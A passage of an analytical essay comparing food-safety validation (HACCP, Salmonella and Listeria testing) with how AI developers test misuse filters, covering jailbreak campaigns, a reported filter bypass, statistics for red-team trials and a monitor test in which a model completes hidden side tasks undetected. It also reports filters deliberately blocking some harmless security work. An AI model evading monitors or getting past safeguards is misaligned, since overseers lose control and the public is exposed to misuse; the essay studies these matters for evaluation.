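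Leaving Cyclospora out would have been easy to defend in advance, because HACCP teams judge largely from experience which hazards are likely enough to include. Between May and August 2025, health authorities reported 1,180 cases of Cyclospora infection acquired in the United States, from all foods together. CDC's *Surveillance of Cyclosporiasis* (2026) compares that figure with the 13,895 reports CDC had received since 1 May 2026. Any team that reassesses its plan this year will surely add the parasite, but on evidence from people who have already fallen ill.

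*Cyclospora probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that Taylor Farms will avoid the hazard by not processing central Mexican iceberg lettuce for the US and Canada during Cyclospora season. This limit is easy to monitor because it is a calendar date, but it will work only as long as the parasite is confined to that season.

### The fight over Salmonella in raw meat

Raw meat also leaves the plant without a step that kills bacteria, and customers are expected to kill them by cooking. FSIS therefore added a direct check on the product when it wrote the 1996 HACCP rule. Its staff would test each plant's raw meat for Salmonella and compare the share of positive samples with a performance standard based on the national average. The standard for ground beef was 7.5%. A plant that failed three series of tests in a row would lose its federal inspectors, and it couldn't legally sell meat without them.

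Supreme Beef, a meat grinder in Texas, began using its HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing that November and found Salmonella in 47% of the samples. A second series the following spring found it in 20.8%. The company protested that its own tests on parallel samples had found only 7.5%, exactly the standard. Five weeks into the third series, FSIS warned that the plant would fail again. Supreme Beef sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave.

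In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), a federal appeals court threw out the Salmonella standard. The law let the department act against meat from a plant whose insanitary conditions might have "rendered" it injurious to health, and the court read that word to mean that the harm has to arise inside the plant. Salmonella often comes in with the raw meat, and a grinding plant has no cooking step to kill it. The law also did not treat Salmonella as an adulterant in raw meat, since ordinary cooking kills it.

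The department replied with its own proxy argument, that a high level of Salmonella indicated that a plant lacked proper controls against dangerous bacteria in general. The judges rejected this because a clean plant that had bought contaminated meat would also fail the standard. They also doubted that FSIS had intended Salmonella as a proxy, since the 1996 rule openly aimed to reduce Salmonella itself.

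The court was right that a Salmonella count can't show whether the contamination came from a filthy grinder or a filthy slaughterhouse upstream. A thermometer likewise can't show whether raw chicken was clean or dirty, because neither measurement isolates the bacteria on the incoming meat. But the source makes no difference to a family eating an undercooked hamburger, and a grinder can at least choose its suppliers. The ruling protected Supreme Beef from blame for other firms' bacteria and left nobody in the supply chain answerable for the total contamination.

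CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the decision left the department unable to close plants for exceeding the standard. Senator Tom Harkin proposed a bill to reverse the decision, and the American Meat Institute opposed it. Observers in Congress gave the bill little chance of passing, according to the television documentary series Frontline.

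FSIS tried again in August 2024, this time with poultry. Its proposal avoided the proxy argument by declaring raw chicken and ground turkey with certain amounts and types of Salmonella adulterated, wherever the bacteria came from. The threshold was 10 cells per gram, and the rule also singled out the most virulent types, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*. Slaughter plants would have had to test birds early in processing and again after chilling, look for trends in the results, and send them to FSIS electronically. Testing at both points would have shown a plant how much contamination arrived with the birds and how much its own process removed.

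FSIS had also considered a limit on the Salmonella in incoming flocks, the quantity at issue in the Supreme Beef case. It dropped the idea because research didn't support any particular threshold and small producers said the burden would overwhelm them.

The agency received 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were unique letters and most of the rest came from organised campaigns (Federal Register, 2025). Commenters argued over the agency's legal authority, the thresholds, the science and the cost to small firms. The National Chicken Council, which represents the industry, called the proposal unnecessary and warned of wasted food and higher prices. It also backed a bill in Congress to deny funding for the rule, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA Withdraws Proposed Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry* (2025). FSIS withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025, promising only to consider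 whether to update the existing performance standards (*Special Alert*, 2025).

In July 2026 the USDA launched what appears to be a voluntary pilot in raw poultry plants, which can choose between biomapping and critical control points, according to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026). Biomapping means counting bacteria at successive points along the line to see where they rise and fall. It could supply some of the evidence that FSIS lacked in 2024, but the pilot doesn't oblige other plants to do anything, and the dispute over false positives will make its results harder to interpret.

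### Looking for Listeria on the floor

Listeria policy has changed faster, perhaps because the law already treats any Listeria in ready-to-eat meat as adulteration. After the Boar's Head outbreak, inspectors began checking every ready-to-eat plant each week for signs of trouble such as condensation, leaking roofs, construction work and positive results from the company's own tests. FSIS also prioritized in-depth reviews of plants that rely on cleaning alone.

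The larger change is in where inspectors take samples. In September 2026, FSIS announced that it would collect four swabs from the plant whenever it samples a ready-to-eat product that is exposed after cooking. Two will come from surfaces that touch food and two from surfaces that don't (Food Safety Magazine, *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*). The programme will start in stages between January and March 2027 (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*). FSIS first tried it in three of its nine districts but hasn't published the results.

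Plants now provide between two and twelve product samples a year, so the swabs will add between 8 and 48. The laboratory will look for every species of Listeria, including harmless ones, because a damp crack that shelters one species will shelter the dangerous one too. Harmless Listeria is therefore another proxy, and it should be a useful one, since it is probably more common than the pathogen and an inspector can find it before anyone is ill. Swabs also have an advantage that the sampling formula doesn't capture, because Listeria in a floor drain may stay for months and give inspectors many chances to find it, while a contaminated package leaves the plant.

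A few swabs can still miss the one dirty drain in a large plant. The pallet jack at Jarratt was one positive among 60 surface samples. FSIS says the programme doesn't replace companies' own testing, which can cover far more surfaces. But a company that swabs a surface and finds Listeria may have to hold or destroy product, so it has some reason not to test thoroughly.

FSIS had planned to go further and rethink its whole approach to Listeria, with recommendations from NACMCF by 2026, but the department abolished the committee before it could make them. According to Henderson's *A 2025 Timeline of U.S. Federal Food Safety Changes*, the administration also dismissed the department's inspector general, Phyllis Fong, in January 2025, soon after she ordered an internal investigation of the outbreak. She was one of 17 inspectors general dismissed at the time.

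### Has HACCP made people healthier?

Canned food offers the best evidence that process control prevents illness. Between 1960 and 1971, botulism outbreaks in the United States killed 42 people, and Food Safety Magazine attributes 26 of those deaths to commercially canned low-acid food. The FDA's canning rules took effect in 1973. Between 1990 and 2000, commercially prepared food caused only five of 160 botulism outbreaks, and those five made ten people ill.

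The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier figure counts deaths, the later one counts cases, and "commercially prepared" covers more than cans. Both differences make the improvement look smaller than it was, since ten cases would mean fewer than ten deaths. Canning also suits this kind of control unusually well because it has one main pathogen, one heating step that kills it, and a sealed container that keeps everything else out. Boar's Head's liverwurst and Taylor Farms' lettuce each lacked at least one of these.

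The trends for Listeria are encouraging but harder to interpret. FSIS credits its Listeria rule and related work with large declines in positive samples over two decades. *We must stick to a zero tolerance policy for listeria* (Food Safety News, 2026), by two Consumer Reports staff, cites an August 2026 study which found that Americans' exposure to Listeria had fallen by about 16% since 2008. The illness rate stayed at about 0.25 cases per 100,000 people a year, although an ageing population should have pushed it up. The article compares this with 0.67 in the European Union and 0.45 in Canada, both of which tolerate low levels of Listeria in some foods.

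They were arguing against relaxing the FDA's zero-tolerance policy, which the agency has signalled it might do. Supporters of the change say that strict rules discourage companies from testing. The 16% decline is evidence against the claim that exposure has risen as a result. The international comparison is much weaker evidence, because Europeans may eat more soft cheese and smoked fish, and countries differ in how thoroughly they look for cases. Even within the United States, the count depends on the method. Surveillance found about 792 infections in 2019, while the CDC estimates that 1,600 people fall ill each year, presumably because many are never diagnosed.

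For meat as a whole, it is hard to show that HACCP had any effect on illness because, as Jenny Scott of the FDA cautioned, better detection can hide better prevention. If HACCP cut illness from meat by 20% while the share of cases that doctors and laboratories detected rose by 25%, the number of reported cases wouldn't change, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Researchers who looked only at reported cases would conclude that the rule had failed.

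The ideal study would compare illness caused by food from plants under HACCP with illness caused by food from similar plants outside it. The 1996 rule nearly allowed this, because the largest plants had to comply two years before the smallest. But most people with food poisoning never learn which food caused it, let alone the size of the plant that made it. Restaurants had also started cooking hamburgers to higher temperatures after the Jack in the Box outbreak, so a fall in illness during the late 1990s could be due as much to restaurant cooking as to HACCP.

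A rule that covers one kind of food is easier to evaluate. The FDA's 2001 juice rule did not cover many other foods, so researchers can use those as a comparison. Suppose juice outbreaks fell from six a year to three while outbreaks from uncovered foods rose from 20 to 30 because of better detection. Without the rule, juice outbreaks should also have risen by half, to nine. The rule would then have prevented six a year, twice the drop in a simple before-and-after count. This method works only if outbreaks from both groups of food would have changed in the same proportion without the rule, and with so few outbreaks, a single bad year could change the answer.

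National totals are also a poor test because ready-to-eat meat and poultry cause so few of the cases. In FSIS's model, they cause about 2,000 cases of salmonellosis a year when plants cook to 6.5 or 7 logs, out of about a million from all sources. Preventing all of them would lower the national total by 0.2%, too little to notice. Most of the benefit of the cooking limits is in the illnesses they prevent, such as the nearly 65,000 extra cases a year that the model predicts at 5 logs, and surveillance systems can't count illnesses that don't happen.

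## How AI safeguards are tested today

AI developers have even fewer cases of harm to count than food regulators do. The harms they most want to prevent, such as a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help, are so rare that a year without one is little evidence that a safeguard works. Developers therefore test the safeguards directly, mostly before release, and then argue from the results that the model is safe enough to sell.

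The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what safeguards an AI model needs, given its capabilities. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. To prevent misuse, all three companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run filters, usually separate AI models, that check what users type and what the model writes and block whatever looks dangerous. They monitor accounts so they can ban people who repeatedly try to misuse the models.

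Testers mostly measure four things. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that they stop by mistake. Testers also record how many hours a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards, and how quickly the developer fixes a weakness once someone finds it.

### Stating the requirement first

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests safeguards as well as models. In 2025, its safeguards team published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five steps for developers. The institute wanted to improve its own testing as well as other people's, according to *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post announcing the paper.

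A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, identifying who might misuse the model and what outcome would be unacceptable. It then describes the safeguards it plans to use, collects evidence that they are sufficient, and plans how to keep assessing them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are enough.

Setting the requirement before testing matters because a developer that tests first can choose a requirement that its results already meet. The requirement also needs to be specific, since a requirement that safeguards be "robust" is too vague to test. If the requirement is that an amateur with a week and $1,000 can't get useful help with a weapon, the developer can hire amateurs, give them that time and money, and see what help they get.

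Each developer, rather than the institute, sets the requirement its safeguards must meet, so a lenient developer could follow all five steps and still release a model with weak filters. But outsiders could see what requirement the developer had set.

### From hours of effort to a level of risk

The AI Security Institute's post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses how to act on test results. It introduces *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), in which Clymer and colleagues work through the argument a hypothetical developer might make.

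The developer hires experts to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort they need to get help with harmful tasks. It feeds that estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much more harm people could do with the AI system than without it. The developer can release the system if the increase stays below a threshold.

To use invented figures, suppose 1,000 people a year would like to use an AI assistant to plan a serious attack, and fewer of them persist the longer it takes to get past the safeguards. One in 1,000 of those who get through carries out an attack they couldn't have managed alone.

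| Hours needed to get past the safeguards | Share of people who persist | Expected extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

If the threshold is 0.01 extra attacks a year, only safeguards that hold for 500 hours pass. The tests supply only the first column, so the developer has to estimate how many people would try, how many would persist and how many would succeed, and there is little data on any of these. If 2% of people persisted for 500 hours instead of 0.1%, the same safeguards would no longer pass.

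The developer's response time matters for the same reason. Suppose someone publishes a shortcut that cuts the effort from 500 hours to 2. The risk then rises to 0.5 attacks a year, which uses up the whole year's allowance in about a week. Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer a month to notice and deal with a growing risk, a figure they call an arbitrary stand-in for a real developer's conservative estimate. A month would be too slow in the invented example, although a real shortcut would probably take time to spread.

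A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests may be good enough for one kind of harm and inadequate for another. The uplift model helps developers tell these cases apart, which they can't do from the catch rate alone. However, two developers acting in good faith could put the same test results into the model and reach opposite conclusions.

Google DeepMind describes a similar plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), using the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model can't give dangerous help even without safeguards. Once a model can give such help, the developer needs a control case, which relies on the safeguards. Either way, the developer aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", which the company doesn't quantify. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body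 decides whether a safety case is adequate before general release.

### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser filters, for customers Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* for version 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes how the cybersecurity filters work.

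These safeguards against cyberattacks have two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on any conversation that looks related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the results from both stages determine whether they are blocked.

An example with invented numbers shows why two stages help. Suppose 100 out of ten million conversations are harmful, and the first stage flags 99% of them along with 0.5% of the harmless ones. It passes on 99 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the second stage keeps 99% of those harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, about 98 harmful and 500 harmless conversations remain. The second stage misses one more harmful conversation but removes 99% of the false alarms.

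To measure the real catch rate, Anthropic ran the filters on examples of harmful exchanges from each category it wants to block. The filters got the maximum score. This is a good result, but it can't show how much harder the examples would have to be before the filters started to miss them. Anthropic doesn't state what score would have been too low for release.

Anthropic also measured how often the filters block people who are looking for software vulnerabilities, by having a language model grade a sample of real traffic. Fable 5.1's filters block defensive work less often than Fable 5's did, but they still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, and it accepts that the filters will stop some harmless work.

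The false alarm rate depends partly on what Anthropic intends to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source. This also blocks defenders who have only the compiled program, but Anthropic counts those blocks as intended, not as false alarms.

Anthropic also judges the filters by what a user ends up getting. When the filters flag a request, most versions of Fable 5.1 pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters fired consistently on all of Anthropic's tests of cyberattack skills, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This comes closer to measuring harm than a catch rate does. But the tests consist of openly cyber-related tasks, so the conclusion holds for real attackers only if the filters also recognise disguised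 requests.

In June 2026, a bypass of Anthropic's safeguards led the US government to put export controls on the company's models. Anthropic had tested the filters before release, and its June system card for Fable 5 described attacks on the cyber safeguards by its own staff and by outsiders. The models returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the bypass "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique, so it is evidence that Anthropic fixed that fault, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop a new technique.

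### Hours of expert testing

OpenAI published a similar figure in April 2025 for its o3 and o4-mini models. Expert testers spent about 1,000 hours collecting conversations in which the models gave dangerous biological information. OpenAI then simulated its new monitor on those conversations, and the monitor blocked 98.7% of them. OpenAI noted that the test didn't account for people who reword a request after it is blocked.

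That gap can matter even when the miss rate is only 1.3%. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 times would succeed at least once 48% of the time. If OpenAI banned the account after five attempts, the chance would be about 6%. A catch rate is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the developer bans accounts and how easily people can open new ones. OpenAI said it would also keep using human monitoring.

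Anthropic's early work on filters shows the tradeoff between catch rates and false alarms. In early 2025, the company reported that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its "constitutional classifiers". None found one method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then built a more permissive version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and the new version refused only 0.38 percentage points more harmless traffic than the unfiltered model. Customers could tolerate this version, unlike the earlier one, but human testers had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the earlier one. When a developer reports expert hours, it is therefore worth checking whether the experts attacked the system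 that was released.

### The previous model as the pass mark

Developers also monitor their own models for harmful actions that nobody asked for. To test its internal monitor, Anthropic has a model attempt hidden side tasks and counts how often it finishes one undetected. On one such test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time.

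Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly more capable of undermining the company's oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. The old model's score serves as a rough pass mark. This kind of comparison is easy to make, but if Anthropic allows each model to be slightly harder to monitor than the last, the total change after several releases could be large without any single comparison looking alarming.

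Anthropic expresses its overall judgement in words rather than numbers. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a safety case about misaligned models, with eight numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Anthropic raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" that month, after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Careful words are better than false precision, but nobody can calculate how many more incidents would raise the rating from low to moderate.

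### What the law makes developers write down

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies, and how it uses outside parties to assess whether those mitigations work. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment.

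The act defines a catastrophe numerically, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no minimum catch rate or number of testing hours. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company that promised a 99% catch rate could be fined for reaching 98%, but a violation would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "appropriate" filters.

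The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more detail. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each of its most capable models, a developer that signs must give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the remaining risk, and must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, leave a safety margin, and use safeguards that withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. The developer still chooses the tiers, the size of the margin and the level of risk it will accept.

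Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet both sets of rules. The framework has two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself and develop new ways to attack.

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. In one test, the model had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic said it had not yet seen novel offensive capability but acknowledged that the model was getting closer to Tier 2, and it cautiously added filters beyond what Tier 1 required. However, no score on the Firefox test would have moved the model up a tier, and the next model has little room to score higher.

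Tests of biological risk have the same problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's system card for the version released in November. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on research problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model did not meet its threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. If a developer named that number in advance, it would be much harder to explain away a bad result.

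### A release on hold

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November that Fable 5.2, with its biology and cybersecurity filters, was available to all users. Three weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that Anthropic had paused further general releases. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

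Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

Press coverage partly confused the hold on releases with another decision. CyberScoop described a six-week delay to a model's release, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the six weeks apply to training the next generation, so that Anthropic can improve its security and alignment. The hold on releases has no set end date and will last until the filters are good enough.

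This is a release condition in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic held back products it could have sold. Amodei called the delays costly, and there is no obvious reason to doubt it. The decision also suggests that Anthropic holds its filters to a higher standard when the model behind them is more capable, which makes sense because each harmful request that gets past them can then do more damage.

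But Amodei's announcement contains no measurable criterion, such as a catch rate that the filters had failed to reach, a limit on false alarms or a number of hours for which they must resist experts. He also didn't say which kinds of misuse the filters handle badly. When Anthropic resumes releases, outsiders will know that the company is satisfied, but not whether the filters improved or the company lowered its standard under commercial pressure.

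Anthropic may be keeping the details private because a list of what the filters miss would help attackers, and because a fixed score could become outdated as people invent new ways to misuse models. It could still publish the filters' catch rate on a secret set of examples, along with the score it requires, and attackers would learn little from that.

Outside evaluators could do some of the checking instead. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. If that access covers the filters and the internal standard, the evaluators could confirm that Anthropic met the standard without publishing it. Their confirmation would be more convincing if Anthropic had also agreed not to release a model over their objections.

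Amodei wants Congress to go further, with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every leading developer. He also suggested that lawmakers could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a developer must pause. The center would then need its own standard for how good a filter has to be, which Anthropic's announcement did not specify.

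## What a validation chain for AI safeguards would need

Anthropic will resume its releases when its filters are good enough. The chicken plant defines "good enough" in advance, in a chain that starts with a named hazard and a regulator's target and ends with a daily log and a written rule for bad readings.

An AI developer could try to build the same chain for a misuse filter. Suppose its assistant could give an amateur useful help with a biological weapon, and the filter has to block that help. The developer could build most of the links with today's methods, but the D-value is the hardest to replace.

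### The hazard and the tolerated risk

The large developers already list biological weapons among their hazards, but a tester needs more than the hazard's name. The developer has to say who is asking, what counts as useful help and who decides. Otherwise one grader will pass an answer that another would fail.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that several duties in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint doesn't define. Agreeing on a definition can take years. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. For the filter, biologists could mark a few thousand sample answers as useful or harmless, and every laboratory could then grade against the same set.

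Mistakes at this stage have caused accidents in other industries too. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its systems failed to meet their safety requirements. The accidents came from requirements that left a hazard uncontrolled, as when the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. Nuclear engineers guard against such gaps by choosing the worst event a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami. An AI developer could likewise choose the worst attacker its safeguards must withstand, for example a biology graduate with three months, $10,000 and no accomplices.

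Somebody then has to decide how much risk to accept. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four industries, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must prove they stay within it. American nuclear operators must keep the chance of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The US aviation regulator aims for less than one critical system failure in a billion flight hours. As of October 2024, each AI developer wrote its own thresholds, mostly in words rather than numbers.

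Numbers aren't the only way to do this. British nuclear operators mainly have to show that any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth. But the British regulator judges each case, while AI developers judge their own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a harsher review. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five developers' frameworks from before April 2025 and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the risk it is willing to leave, with the reasoning behind each number. They expect that honest estimates would show that development should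 stop. Readers who doubt this can still support the request, because published numbers would let outsiders check who is right.

With a tolerated risk in hand, the developer can use the formula that gives the log reduction for chicken:

R = log (dangerous requests per year / tolerated dangerous answers per year)

Suppose 10,000 requests a year come from people who seriously want a weapon, and the regulator accepts 0.1 dangerous answers a year, or one a decade. Then R is 5, so the filter may miss one request in 100,000. Filters that stop 98.7% or 99% of harmful requests, like those in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published tests, achieve about 2 logs.

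A safeguard's failure rate depends on the denominator used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the failure targets of traditional safety engineering, one in a million operations or less, with tests in which attackers got past AI safeguards tens of percent of the time. It adds that the gap may be smaller than it looks, depending on how people use the system. If the assistant in the example handles a billion conversations a year, a 2-log filter lets through 100 dangerous answers, or one in ten million conversations. That rate is a tenth of one in a million but a thousand times the regulator's limit.

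Nobody knows the starting load, meaning the number of harmful requests in every 10,000. FSIS could survey raw meat to measure its starting load, but a developer that counts only what its filter flags leaves out the harmful requests the filter misses. It could instead have separate graders read a random sample of traffic. But if one conversation in 100,000 contained a serious request, a sample of 300,000 conversations would still have a 5% chance of containing none, and the graders would have to recognise disguised requests.

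### Counting clean trials

The developer now has to show that its filter misses no more than one request in 100,000. The simplest evidence is a long run of attacks that all fail. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n, the same formula that gives the chance of missing contaminated chicken. The highest miss rate that is still plausible after a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

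(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

| Claim | Highest miss rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logs | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 logs | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 logs | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 7 logs | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single miss raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need some 474,000 trials to support 5 logs.

Trials cost far less here than in food, because a computer can send 300,000 prompts overnight without destroying anything. It is much harder to write 300,000 attacks that differ from each other. Suppose the developer writes 100 attacks and runs 30 variations of each. If m is the number of variations per attack and ρ is the correlation between their results, the 3,000 trials are worth only:

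n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, that is equivalent to 194 independent trials, which support an upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate, or 1.8 logs instead of 3. The remedy is to add more original attacks, just as one would add more lots if several chicken samples came from the same lot. If an automated grader overlooks half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test should shift the odds between the hypothesis that the harm rate is p and the hypothesis that it is half of p. If p is 1%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds on the higher rate and 458 cut them tenfold. But if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds. The imaginary filter's target is just below that rate.

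Kaur then checked eight existing test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. One consequence is that a single failure can be stronger evidence than a test with no failures. In a 520-prompt test, this is true when the failure rate being tested for is below about 0.13%, and the reverse is true above that.

A skilled attacker can provide more evidence about a filter than a list of prompts. If a team breaks a bad filter 90% of the time and a good one only 10% of the time, a single failure cuts the odds that the filter is bad by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a list would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If a team breaks good and bad filters equally often, its failure provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Developers could measure a team's success rates on good and bad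 filters by hiring it to attack several, some of them secretly weakened. The expert hours that large developers publish would be much more informative alongside such a comparison.

### Can a forecast replace the D-value?

Food microbiologists estimate a seven-log reduction by extending a straight line from the counts they can make. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that AI testing has no such line to extend. They think random tests and expert attacks on a system that nobody understands from the inside give "very low confidence", and that the field needs theories that lead "from something measured to something useful".

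The nearest candidate comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic. A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that draws a refusal 9,999 times may draw a harmful answer once. The researchers call the chance that a given prompt draws a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. This probability gives more information than a single pass or fail, just as a bacterial count gives more information than a positive test.

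The prompt with the highest elicitation probability matters most, and with more prompts the highest one tends to be higher. To predict how much higher, the team converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts:

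highest score among n prompts ≈ −(ln n + b) / a

The team estimates a and b from the ten highest scores in a small test and extends the line. Each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the number of logs between the worst prompt's p and certain success (p = 1) by a constant factor, which is two-thirds in this invented example.

| Prompts | Logs below certainty | Chance that the worst prompt works on one try |
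|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that stopped after 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful answers, and would have missed that the worst of a million prompts gets one about once in 15 tries.

To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team calculated the probability that four Claude models of the time would answer with one particular harmful sentence, using the models' own probabilities without generating any text. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 and compared the forecasts with the actual results. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of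 the actual result 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sizes.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the forecasts that missed were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind because they understate the risk, just as a thermometer that reads high can make undercooked food look safe.

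One exact sentence is a crude proxy for harm, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. Errors were much smaller there, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

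This is evidence that rare failures can follow a law, though a weaker one than the D-value's. The team never tested a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, while a developer that tests 1,000 prompts and serves a billion has to forecast across six. The researchers expect the line to continue, but food scientists expected the same of theirs, and the Salmonella on Cano and colleagues' chicken wings survived longer than calculated. The team also drew its test prompts and its "deployment" prompts from the same source, so the results don't show whether the method works when attackers change tactics. Finally, the team measured only the model's own refusals. To cover a filter, the developer would have to measure, for each prompt, the chance that the model gives a harmful answer and the filter lets it through.

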